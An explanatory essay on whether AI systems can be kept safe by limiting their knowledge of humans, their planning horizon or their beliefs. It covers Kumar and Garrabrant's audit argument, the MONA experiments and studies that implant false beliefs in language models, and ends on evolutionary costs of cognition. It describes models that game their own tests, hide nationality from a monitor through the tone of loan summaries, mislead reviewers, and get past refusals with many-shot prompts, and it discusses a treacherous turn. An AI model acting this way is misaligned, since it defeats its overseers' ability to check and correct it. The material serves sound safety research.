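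The main example is an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in isolation on invented city data, then on more unusual data to see whether it still works. It produces reasonable-looking designs, along with metrics and arguments in their favour. The developers must decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build the result.

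Suppose 80% of its designs are good, and human reviewers normally approve 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. If the AGI knows only about transit, the probability that an approved design is good is

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 95%.

Now suppose that the AGI also has an accurate model of the reviewers and has used it to make every design convincing, so that they approve 90% of the bad designs as well. The probability becomes

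(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 80%,

which is what it was before the review. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an *independent audit*. They compare it to a student who prepares by studying past exams instead of the subject, and whose marks then reveal less about how well the student knows the subject.

Even without a human model, the audit isn't fully independent, because developers who reject flawed designs and debug the AGI until they see no more flaws may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection for hidden flaws to be weaker than it would be with a human model, because it acts only when the developers revise the system. An AGI with a human model can optimise for approval throughout its search for a design.

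A reader of the article suggested a partial substitute for an independent audit. Developers could train a system on deliberately distorted ratings, then judge its output by the undistorted ones. If the system still avoided everything rated unacceptable in the undistorted set, that would be some evidence that it could cope with flawed judgement. The evidence would be weaker if real human judgement is flawed in ways the developers hadn't tried.

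Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. If a bug makes an AGI pursue puzzle-solving without limit, people might die as a side effect. If the bug instead reverses the sign of a goal based on human happiness, the AGI would actively cause misery. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training GPT-2 on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of a penalty, which kept the text fluent. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. Because the model had learned from the ratings what people disliked, the result was much worse than gibberish.

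A good model of human psychology also helps a system find loopholes people overlook and predict how people will respond to its behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore consider human modelling close to manipulation "in design space", so that a small error in building a system for one could produce a system that does the other. How close they are must depend on the model. Another reader gave the example of a police analyst's formula for predicting which crimes detectives will solve, which does little to help anyone build a program that could commit a crime that detectives can't solve.

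Kumar and Garrabrant describe three further dangers of modelling humans. An AGI that accurately encodes people's values gives outsiders something to threaten, although this could happen to any system with goals, with or without a bug. A detailed model of a person might matter morally, as in Yudkowsky's worry about mind crime. And because people pursue goals, a system that searches for ways to predict them may create a component that pursues its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this last danger only slightly more likely.

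### Whether such a system would be useful

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that an AGI without human models might be hard to use. Even if it could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, people would still have to work out how to improve the world with it, and it couldn't tell them which uses they would regret. It would also be bad at inferring requirements that people leave unstated, such as breathable air in the tunnels when they order a cheap transit system.

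An AI can also pick up information about people from its tasks. A transit system has to suit human bodies and working hours, and even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever designed it. Doing some tasks well may also require a system to reproduce part of human thinking, which may be hard to separate from information about what people prefer. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all.

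Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought the article understated these difficulties. He measured a system's knowledge of people's wishes in bits, where each bit halves the number of behaviours the system might choose, so twenty bits reduce a million possible behaviours to about one. He argued that the most useful systems will obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, but that a system with that much information understands people very well, even if nobody gave it an explicit human model. In his view, safety methods such as penalties for side effects seem to avoid human models only because their supporters argue that they are safe, not that they are useful.

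He also questioned when the research would matter. Developers would have to choose not to build the more useful kind of AI, and that would require either strong global coordination or one developer with a large lead. That developer would then have to use its AI to stop others from building dangerous systems. An AI without human models couldn't predict how society would respond, so people would have to do most of the planning.

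### The 2021 discussion

Garrabrant and Shah argued about this in February 2021, and Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, supervisors might learn to look inside a system and distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing legitimate thoughts about people from manipulative ones. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to check than a ban on manipulation.

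Supervisors can train a system by judging only its results, or by also judging the reasoning behind them. Judging the reasoning should make the system safer, but Shah conceded that it also teaches the system about the people judging it. He guessed, with numbers he admitted making up, that this would multiply a physics system's information about people by ten but add only about 1% to a marketing system's, since a marketing system has to know about people anyway.

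A developer who avoids human models therefore gives up some oversight. If nobody judges a physics system's reasoning, that reasoning has to develop through something like evolution, and people may not understand the result. Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was greater. He wanted more work on systems without human models mainly because few people were studying them and he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan.

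Shah still wouldn't have put resources into it. He favoured training AI systems in stages to learn from human experts with AI assistants, which he thought was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. He was more optimistic than Garrabrant that oversight would work. He also thought a science system would be less dangerous when slightly smarter than people, but much more dangerous when far smarter. If it had goals, it might want more resources, quickly learn about the people who controlled them, and then carry out a treacherous turn. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such a system forever.

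So their remaining disagreement was mostly about which approach could work. Shah did support steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which developers can do without new techniques.

### Human text and science-only training

Current language models are very far from the behaviourist genie. They learn from text full of what its writers believed, wanted and misunderstood, and developers often train them further on human ratings. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded less than a tenth of the documents to remove one area of biology, but a filter for information about people would have to discard nearly all of them.

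*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. This is similar to the failure in the transit example. The experiments don't show that the models could track what a particular person believed, since a model can also learn by trial and error that certain phrases win approval.

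Garrabrant's alternative was to train a system only on science and mathematics. It might learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, as programs have learned the board game Go by playing against themselves. He suggested using mathematical questions and physics simulations, and another participant suggested differential equations. Kumar and Garrabrant had earlier proposed training an AI in a virtual world generated by a program, which would contain far less information about people than human text and video do.

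Narrow systems of this kind already exist. Shah mentioned AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The genome model Evo 2 also learned from data with very little about human minds. But predicting proteins is much narrower than doing science in general, and Shah expected that it would nearly always be easier for an AI to learn reasoning from people. Training on scientific papers would be a compromise at best, because scientists write papers to persuade other scientists.

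It is also unclear how a system trained this way would be used. Garrabrant suggested, as what he called a silly plan, having it invent brain-scanning technology and build an enormous computer. People could then simulate many human thinkers to work on the problems the system couldn't. In the meantime, the system might not be safe even if it knew nothing about humans. One participant pointed out that an AI that understood agents in general could attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant agreed that an AI thinking about agents was already frightening, though less so than one thinking about humans, and he didn't know whether very powerful science was possible without thinking about agents.

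A reader of the transcript suggested a milder version, in which an AI would have the social understanding of a five-year-old and unlimited ability in physical tasks. Its developers would have to stop it from learning more about people while it worked for them.

Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considered a narrower use for such ignorance. A model that learns to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. A model that knew nothing about people would be more likely to learn to answer honestly. Christiano rejected the method because anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and the training questions and answers show how people describe the world. He was also uneasy about any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable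 system.

Checking for leaks is difficult too. A developer can train a second network to read a hidden fact from the first network's internal activity, and keep adjusting the first until the second fails. This can work for an applicant's race in a credit-scoring system, because race varies between applicants and the second network has to read it from the first network's activity. But general facts about people are the same in every case, so according to a comment under Christiano's post, a second network trained to answer questions about people may learn the answers itself. Its success would then reveal nothing about the first network.

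### Rewarding only the next step

A system that cannot plan will have trouble carrying out a long deception, however much it knows about people. But short-sightedness also limits what the system can achieve. For example, Legg and Hutter's agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs the playground slide to collect the larger reward.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid most of this drawback with MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), a method that changes what training rewards. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. In a multi-step hack, the system can earn the high reward only by combining two or more steps.

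At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds an approval score, A:

r₀ + A.

An overseer sets the approval score by estimating how useful the action will be later, without seeing what happens. A MONA system can therefore learn to climb the slide if the overseer understands why climbing is a good idea.

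Suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward for the program is the share of its own tests that the program passes. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, because the overseer checks only whether each test is correct. The program earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. In ordinary training with γ equal to 1, both rewards count towards the choice of tests, so trivial tests are favoured by 1.9 to 1.5. Under MONA, only the 0.9 for the tests counts, so nothing in the reward pushes the system towards trivial tests, even though the overseer hasn't noticed the problem.

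Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on simple programming problems. They told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs earned high rewards but did badly on separate high-quality tests. It earned less reward under MONA but wrote better programs. Both versions wrote trivial tests at times during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

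In their second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The ordinarily trained model scored higher than should have been possible without information about nationality, yet it rarely triggered the monitor because it had learned to hide that information in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio approvingly. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary included a warning that the margin was extremely low. Such changes greatly reduced the ordinarily trained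 model's score but hardly affected the score of the MONA version, which was about as high as possible without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. They suspect that it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third experiment placed a simple program on a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The program earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The game ended when the camera detected a box going in. With a long planning horizon, the program blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it pushed in only one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but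 at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

The source of the approval was crucial. In another version of the loan experiment, a separate, fixed model made the decision, and the approval score was based on the measured result. The system then learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, even though its own training was still short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could also reintroduce the problem, because traders who noticed the hidden nationality would bet on a high score without telling the overseer why.

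MONA has limits even when the overseer's approval is sound. It doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. An agent trained with it is also unlikely to find brilliant plans that its overseer can't appreciate, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top Go players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for current systems, whose reward hacks people can still mostly detect and correct. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

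### Unable to foresee or not rewarded for it

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system's reward gives it an incentive to influence only the current step, including the approval score, whereas ordinary training gives it an incentive to influence all later steps too. The proof concerns the reward, not what the system can predict. They note that the system may be able to carry out an undetectable hack but has no incentive to pursue the reward it would earn later.

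Only a system that cannot foresee the consequences has a cognitive deficiency. A tester might look for the difference in the programming example.

| Experiment | System that cannot foresee the second step | System trained with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what trivial tests will lead to | Cannot work it out | May predict the easy reward correctly |
| Approve of thorough tests | Learns to write them without foreseeing the benefit | Learns to write them and may foresee the benefit |
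| Reward the total over both steps | May acquire the hack by trial and error | May plan the hack deliberately |

The last row shows that a real inability may offer less protection than MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so it can train a multi-step hack into a system that has no foresight, much as evolution gave spiders webs without an understanding of flies. MONA removes the reward for the hack whether or not the system could have planned it. A system that can't foresee consequences may also do ordinary damage, such as deleting a folder because it can't predict that somebody will need it tomorrow.

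The camera experiment is the closest of the three to a real deficiency. Its program has a one-step horizon, so it does not calculate what happens after its next move, and the approval score makes up for the missing calculation. The language models had no such restriction. Like machine C, they may have an ability they don't use, and retraining them on total reward could restore the incentive to plan hacks without teaching them to foresee anything new. They might also pursue long plans for reasons unrelated to this training, since MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create.

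MONA also works against a limit on how well an AI can model humans. The system still has an incentive to raise its approval score, and it could do so by convincing a human overseer that a bad action will turn out well. A behaviourist genie would be poor at this, but each approval score would give it more information about what the overseer finds convincing.

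## Whether false beliefs and blocked thoughts would last

A behaviourist genie would have to stay ignorant about minds while it learned more about everything else. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that a narrow limit like this cannot last in a system that reasons well in general. His argument applies to missing or false beliefs, and to a trained reluctance to act on what the system knows. Researchers have since deliberately given language models false beliefs and then tried to talk the models out of them.

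### Three options for an unwelcome fact

Soares starts with the case where an AI could get more of what it pursues by deceiving its operators. This is a fact about the AI's situation, because it depends on the operators, the task and the rest of the world. Developers who don't want the AI to exploit this fact have to make it false, keep the AI from noticing it, or keep the AI from using it.

Making it false means arranging matters so that honesty really does serve the AI's goals best. Suppose a successful lie gains the AI 1 point, a lie that the operators catch costs it 9 points, and they catch a fraction d of its lies. Lying then pays only if

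(1 − d) × 1 > d × 9,

which means that they catch fewer than one lie in ten. Better monitoring can therefore make the fact false for a while. But d also depends on how well the AI lies, and a much more capable system might push it below a tenth. To make the fact false for any system, however capable, developers would have to give it goals that deception never serves. Soares considers this as hard as solving the alignment problem in full.

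The other two options conflict with his view of intelligence. He writes that half of intelligence is working out truths from cryptic hints, and the other half is working out advantages from them. To miss one particular truth, or fail to take one particular advantage, an AI would have to be bad at this on a single subject while doing it extremely well on all others.

### The round Earth

Soares gives the example of an AI whose developers want to keep it from learning that the Earth is round. While the AI is weak, they can give it the writings of people who think the Earth is flat. Later it learns some trigonometry, how shadows work and where cities are, all of which it needs for other purposes. Then it learns about the shadows in two Egyptian cities, Alexandria and Syene. It combines these facts, as the Greek scholar Eratosthenes did more than 2,000 years ago, and concludes that the Earth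 is round.

In round numbers, the Sun is directly above Syene at noon in midsummer, so a vertical stick there casts no shadow. In Alexandria, about 800 km to the north, a one-metre stick casts a shadow of 12.6 cm. The Sun's angle θ from the vertical satisfies

tan θ = 0.126, so θ ≈ 7.2°,

which is a fiftieth of a full circle. If the Sun is so far away that its rays arrive parallel, 800 km must be a fiftieth of the way round the Earth, and the whole circumference is about 40,000 km.

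These two shadows fit a round Earth, but they fit a flat Earth equally well if the Sun is only 800 ÷ 0.126 ≈ 6,300 km up, and an AI that was sure the Earth was flat might conclude that the Sun is that close. But 4,000 km north of Syene, a one-metre stick would cast a shadow of about 63 cm if the Earth were flat and the Sun that close, and about 73 cm if the Earth were round. The developers would have to hide or falsify that measurement too, and then whatever else conflicted with a nearby Sun. Soares calls lies contagious for this reason.

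Soares argues that there may be no moment when the AI is only slightly confident that the Earth is round, and so no chance to train the idea out of it early. The steps that lead up to the discovery are improvements in trigonometry and geography, which nobody wants to remove, and the last step can happen all at once.

The developers might instead let the AI know the truth but train it to avoid any plan that relies on it. Soares expects the AI to reach the same fact later by a route that the training didn't cover. His human example is Paul Tibbets, who flew the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, though his mother presumably taught him not to hurt people. Very few people could kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but the inhibition that stops them didn't stop Tibbets from dropping a bomb. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Soares argues more generally that habits of thought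 that are each useful and harmless can recombine to get around a blocked one.

He also complains that people who choose this third option tend to give the AI a job that depends on the forbidden fact. In the illustration, they want the AI to put satellites into geosynchronous orbit without ever using the fact that the Earth is round.

### The premises and the objections to them

Set out step by step, the argument is:

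1. Truths are connected, so a fact leaves traces in many other facts.
2. General methods of inference can reach such a fact by many paths, and blocking one path leaves the rest open.
3. Developers can't remove those methods without ruining the system for the work they want it to do.
4. So a narrow limit on what the system believes or uses will fail, or the system will be crippled.

The first premise does not hold for every fact. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62^12 possibilities, about 3 × 10^21, and an AI cannot deduce the right one from general knowledge such as trigonometry. The date of a secret meeting is nearly as hard to deduce. Soares could correctly reply that people write passwords down and meetings leave hotel bills, so an AI with access to enough records would find out anyway. Keeping such a fact from the AI is then an ordinary security problem, and the limit lasts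 as long as the records stay out of reach, however clever the system is.

Most dangerous knowledge is neither as isolated as a password nor as connected to other facts as the shape of the Earth. Part of it follows from general principles, and part consists of results that somebody had to measure in a laboratory. Filtered models can likewise infer some of what their training left out. The fact that worries Soares most, that misleading a human supervisor could be useful, is closely connected to other facts because nearly any task with a supervisor contains hints of it.

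The second premise needs numbers. The argument looks sound for a reasoner with unlimited ability and time, but real systems have limited amounts of both. Suppose a system has a probability p of stumbling on the truth in any one task, and the tasks are independent. The probability that the limit survives n tasks is

(1 − p)^n.

If the limit has a one in 100,000 chance of failing on each task, it has a 99% chance of lasting through 1,000 tasks but only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting through a million. If the developers block nine of ten equally likely paths to failure, the chance of failure per task falls to one in a million, and the chance of lasting through a million tasks rises to 37%. Blocking paths can therefore be worthwhile even though it never closes all of them.

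A limit also needs to last only as long as people use the system. A company that replaces its model every year doesn't need a false belief to last ten. Language models' weights are usually fixed after release, so a model loses what it works out in one conversation unless somebody saves it or the system keeps notes. The weakness of this objection is that nobody knows p, the chance of a discovery, in advance. That chance presumably rises with the system's ability, and some discoveries need to happen only once to matter.

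Whether the third premise holds depends on the AI's job. A program that plans deliveries within one town doesn't need to know the shape of the Earth, so its developers could leave out astronomy without making it worse at its job. Soares accepts this, and allows that people might choose the system's work carefully and limit how much it models the world, or use an AI so narrow that it rarely needs to work out truths from hints. His argument applies to an AI that finds truths and advantages its developers could not have found, because they can't give it that ability and also know which truths it will find.

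One objection is that many intelligent people hold false beliefs all their lives, including some who know plenty of trigonometry. One reply is that these beliefs rarely cause them problems, and that a flat-Earth believer who had to navigate ships across the Pacific would soon have difficulty. People also protect such beliefs by avoiding the subject, distrusting critics and spending time with others who agree. Developers could try to build similar habits into a machine, but these are hard to confine to one subject, and a system that dismissed unwelcome evidence in general would be bad at science.

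Even so, the objection exposes a gap in the argument. A system will correct a false belief only if it is inclined to question the belief as well as able to refute it. How inclined a network is to question its beliefs depends on its training, and researchers can test this.

### Implanting a false belief

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (April 2025), Wang, Griffin and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere describe a method for implanting beliefs. They count a model as believing a statement if it behaves consistently with the statement in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

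The method begins with a detailed description of a world in which the false statement is true. A language model lists the kinds of documents that might mention the statement there, such as news articles and textbooks. It then plans individual documents, writes them and revises them to agree with the description. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents, usually 40,000, as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

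Wang and colleagues tried 12 falsehoods, mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some concerned recent events, such as the claim that an airliner that crashed in South Korea had landed safely. Others were absurd, such as the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. The models came to believe a wide range of the falsehoods, but not the most absurd ones. In the hardest test, the model saw the true and false descriptions side by side and had to choose which was more likely. Belief on this test fell steadily as the falsehoods became less plausible.

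One falsehood was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem, but recognised the true one when it saw both descriptions. The cube law conflicts with much of what a model learns in pretraining. Under that law, a planet's year would grow with the square of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years. It actually lasts 11.9, which fits the inverse-square law.

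In another experiment, Wang and colleagues told a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, and implanted through training the false belief that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. The model sometimes added such comments, which would help a reviewer find the flaws. Yet on the side-by-side test it nearly always recognised the belief as false. Stating the claim in the prompt, without the training, had the same effect. A model can therefore act on a statement it can identify as false, and can also solve a problem without using a truth it recognises. The gravity case is a small example of Soares's third option, although the model gave the truth when asked a different question.

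Wang and colleagues also tried the method as a form of unlearning. They trained Haiku on false information about four dangerous subjects, including how to make ricin, and then used a prompt with 400 examples to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false information. Its recipe for a Molotov cocktail listed orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint. Its score on university chemistry questions didn't fall in the two cases they checked. However, an automated attack that had failed against the original model got past the refusals of the altered models, so the training made them somewhat less safe. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a little further training would recover the truth, as it does after many other kinds of unlearning.

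### Measuring the depth of a belief

One critic of the method compared implanted beliefs to what Soviet party members learned from *Pravda* and repeated on the right occasions, perhaps without believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) designed tests to distinguish repetition from deeper belief. They implanted 24 falsehoods, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for three properties, and compared fine-tuning on documents with two methods that require less computation, stating the falsehood persuasively in the prompt and editing the relevant weights directly.

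*Generality* is whether the model uses the belief in tasks that don't mention it. One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, discuss heat safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had learned the falsehood from documents or from the prompt generally used it, while the directly edited models mostly didn't.

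*Robustness* is whether the belief survives pressure. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the falsehood, or had a second model argue against the falsehood for four turns. Models given the falsehood only in a prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model.

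The third property concerns the network's *internal representations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, in this case to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out.

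| Kind of falsehood | Example | Under questioning and debate | Strict probe detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
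| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Some gave way | Yes |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the original model often found the false version more plausible before any training. The last column may also mislead, since a network can represent a statement differently without disbelieving it. The invented documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have been detecting this difference in wording.

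Slocum and colleagues also addressed the *Pravda* comparison fairly directly. They told an ordinary model to pretend that a falsehood was true. It gave the false answers to plain questions but was bad at maintaining the falsehood when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The model trained on documents maintained the falsehood much better under the same instruction, so it was doing something other than pretending.

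### More reasoning, larger models

Slocum and colleagues found that more reasoning did not consistently weaken six false beliefs implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked the model to look for contradictions with other things it knew, and to think in up to 30 steps, as if it had a full working day, or for a fixed number of tokens. In one case the model considered the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but settled on 450°F. It switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it switched on the more plausible falsehoods, it usually went from the truth to the falsehood.

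Across three families of open models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the falsehoods stayed level or rose with size. Wang and colleagues had found much the same with three Claude models and the most absurd falsehoods. The strongest models that Slocum and colleagues tried were from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which they trained on invented conversations because OpenAI's service didn't accept plain documents. The method worked best on the largest GPT-4.1 model. However, they had developed it on a Llama model, and some other families scored about 20% lower on the harder tests.

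Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would resist false beliefs if it knew that developers implant them. They first trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' description of the method, and the beliefs they then implanted took hold just as well. They also put warnings at the top of the training documents, including one that called the text a "fake document from Makebelievistan", but these weakened only the beliefs that were glaringly false. When the researchers asked a model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised them as false, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

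Beginning the invented conversations with an instruction to pretend that the falsehood was true did prevent the model from forming the false belief. The model played along during training and answered truthfully once the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A future model might keep its true beliefs in the same way if it treated suspicious training documents as a role to play without being told to.

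### Whether the experiments support Soares

The pattern in the table fits his first premise. The false inverse cube law of gravity, which conflicts with the orbit of every planet, was harder to implant than a golfer's false career decision, which affects little beyond some tournament records. But Slocum and colleagues sorted their falsehoods by plausibility, and the probability the original model gave the false answer predicted success fairly well, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests. Obvious errors are usually both implausible and connected to many other facts. To separate the effects of plausibility and connectedness, researchers would need some falsehoods that are implausible but isolated, such as a ridiculous middle name for a minor politician, and others that are plausible but have many consequences.

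Connections between facts also make it hard to implant a falsehood cleanly. If a model comes to believe that astronomers found a new planet in 2025, it should also expect new astronomy textbooks. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to measure such effects. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the change spread to related beliefs as it should, but also disturbed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept its unrelated beliefs intact but didn't always adjust the related ones. Some of the larger model's old beliefs presumably contradicted the new one, and a system that checked its beliefs against each other could find the conflict. Slocum and colleagues found that an implanted belief spreads further when the documents used to implant it are more varied, which should leave fewer contradictions.

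Opinions may be harder to spread than facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the effect was weaker on questions further from the original topics.

The training also leaves traces that could reveal a false belief. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on one narrow subject biases a model's internal activity so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. When Slocum and colleagues simply asked their models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted one. Mixing in ordinary web text and putting a special tag in front of each invented document made the models bring up the subject less often, but didn't eliminate the effect. A system that knew which of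 its beliefs to suspect would have a much easier search than Soares's AI, which doesn't know that anyone has misled it.

The reasoning experiments are the strongest evidence against a simple version of his argument, in which a model that thinks longer will correct itself. Qwen had enough knowledge to doubt the cake temperature but still didn't reject it. As with people, the inclination to question seems to have been missing. Slocum and colleagues suspect that developers don't currently train models to criticise their own firmly held beliefs. Developers might start to, because a model that can find its own mistakes is more useful, but Slocum and colleagues also think this skill may be too specialised for anyone to train deliberately.

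These tests were also short. Slocum and colleagues stopped at about 1,200 tokens, less than a thousand words, because the model only repeated itself after that. Soares has in mind a system that spends months on research and invents new methods. The models tested were also much weaker than such a system, and both sets of experiments came before systems such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

The results on model size are harder to interpret. They count against the idea that every gain in ability slightly weakens a false belief. But Soares expects a system to discover the truth suddenly, once it has all the pieces, so a flat trend among models that lack some of the pieces doesn't contradict him. The argument then makes no clear prediction about any model that researchers can test today. Anyone who accepts it has to rely mainly on its premises, and how well the second and third hold varies greatly between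 uses.

A stricter test could at least show whether a model has kept the truth. Researchers could implant 100 falsehoods, train the model to pick out 50 of them, and see whether it then recognised the other 50. Wang and colleagues propose a similar standard, which counts a belief as fully implanted only if the model can't tell it from a true one even after being trained to. The strict probe is a similar test of the network's internal activity, and most of the falsehoods outside recent news failed it.

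Deceiving models at scale might also make the deception less effective. Wang and colleagues warn that models that expect their beliefs to be altered may stop trusting what people tell them, even when it is true. They recommend caution outside research, and suggest that a developer who releases an altered model should tell it about the alteration without saying which facts are false. This could preserve some trust, but it would also give the model a reason to look for the false beliefs.

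A model could check a false belief in the course of ordinary work. Wang and colleagues say they haven't thoroughly tested how prolonged exposure to contrary information affects a model, but they expect that an agent that regularly handles outside information may gradually correct itself. In their experiments, the evidence about cakes was all text. A model that controlled a real oven at 450°F would also have the burnt cakes as evidence.

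## When natural selection favours weaker or biased cognition

Natural selection removes a poor memory or a false belief only if it leaves its owner with fewer surviving offspring. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974 that if fools have more children than wise men, selection will favour folly to that degree. McKay and Dennett (2009) quote him in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, where they look for false beliefs that evolution has favoured.

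A cognitive limit can raise fitness in three ways. The demands of better cognition, such as energy for the brain, may outweigh its benefits. One kind of mistake may be so much less harmful than another that an animal does better by making it often to avoid the other. Or other animals may respond to the limit in a way that helps the animal that has it. An animal that saves energy on its brain is less capable, but one that avoids the more harmful mistakes may know as much as any other and only act differently on what it knows.

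### The cost of a better brain

Brains use a lot of energy for their size. If a better memory brings an animal 5% more food but uses up 8% more, a forgetful rival has more left over for growing and breeding. A good memory is worth more, though, where food is scattered than where it is everywhere.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki tested this idea on fruit flies. In every generation they gave adult flies an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly to lay eggs on, and made one of them bitter with quinine. A few hours later they offered both jellies without the quinine, and bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. A fly that remembered the bitter taste was therefore more likely to leave descendants. By about the fifteenth generation, the flies had clearly become better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter.

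In 2003, Mery and Kawecki reported that fruit fly larvae from populations selected for better learning did worse than larvae from unselected populations when they had to compete for scarce food. The flies had been selected for learning where to lay eggs, which larvae don't do, so the ability was harmful even when it wasn't being used. This effect may not be specific to learning. According to *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete*, fruit flies selected for fast development, or for resistance to disease or parasites, also became worse competitors.

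A similar experiment on parasitic wasps found a much smaller disadvantage to fast learning. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps selected for fast learning with unselected ones and found no difference in lifespan under comfortable conditions, body fat, leg length or number of eggs. The only sign of a disadvantage was that learning ability slowly declined when the researchers stopped selecting for it. The disadvantages of learning therefore vary among insects.

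Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies directly for brain size. Since they could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, they let each pair breed at least twice first. They then worked out how much heavier or lighter each parent's brain was than its body length predicted, and added the two figures for each pair. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that they started with three groups of 75 pairs, and used the offspring of the top quarter to found three large-brained lines and those of the bottom quarter to found three small-brained ones. In later generations they bred from the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs.

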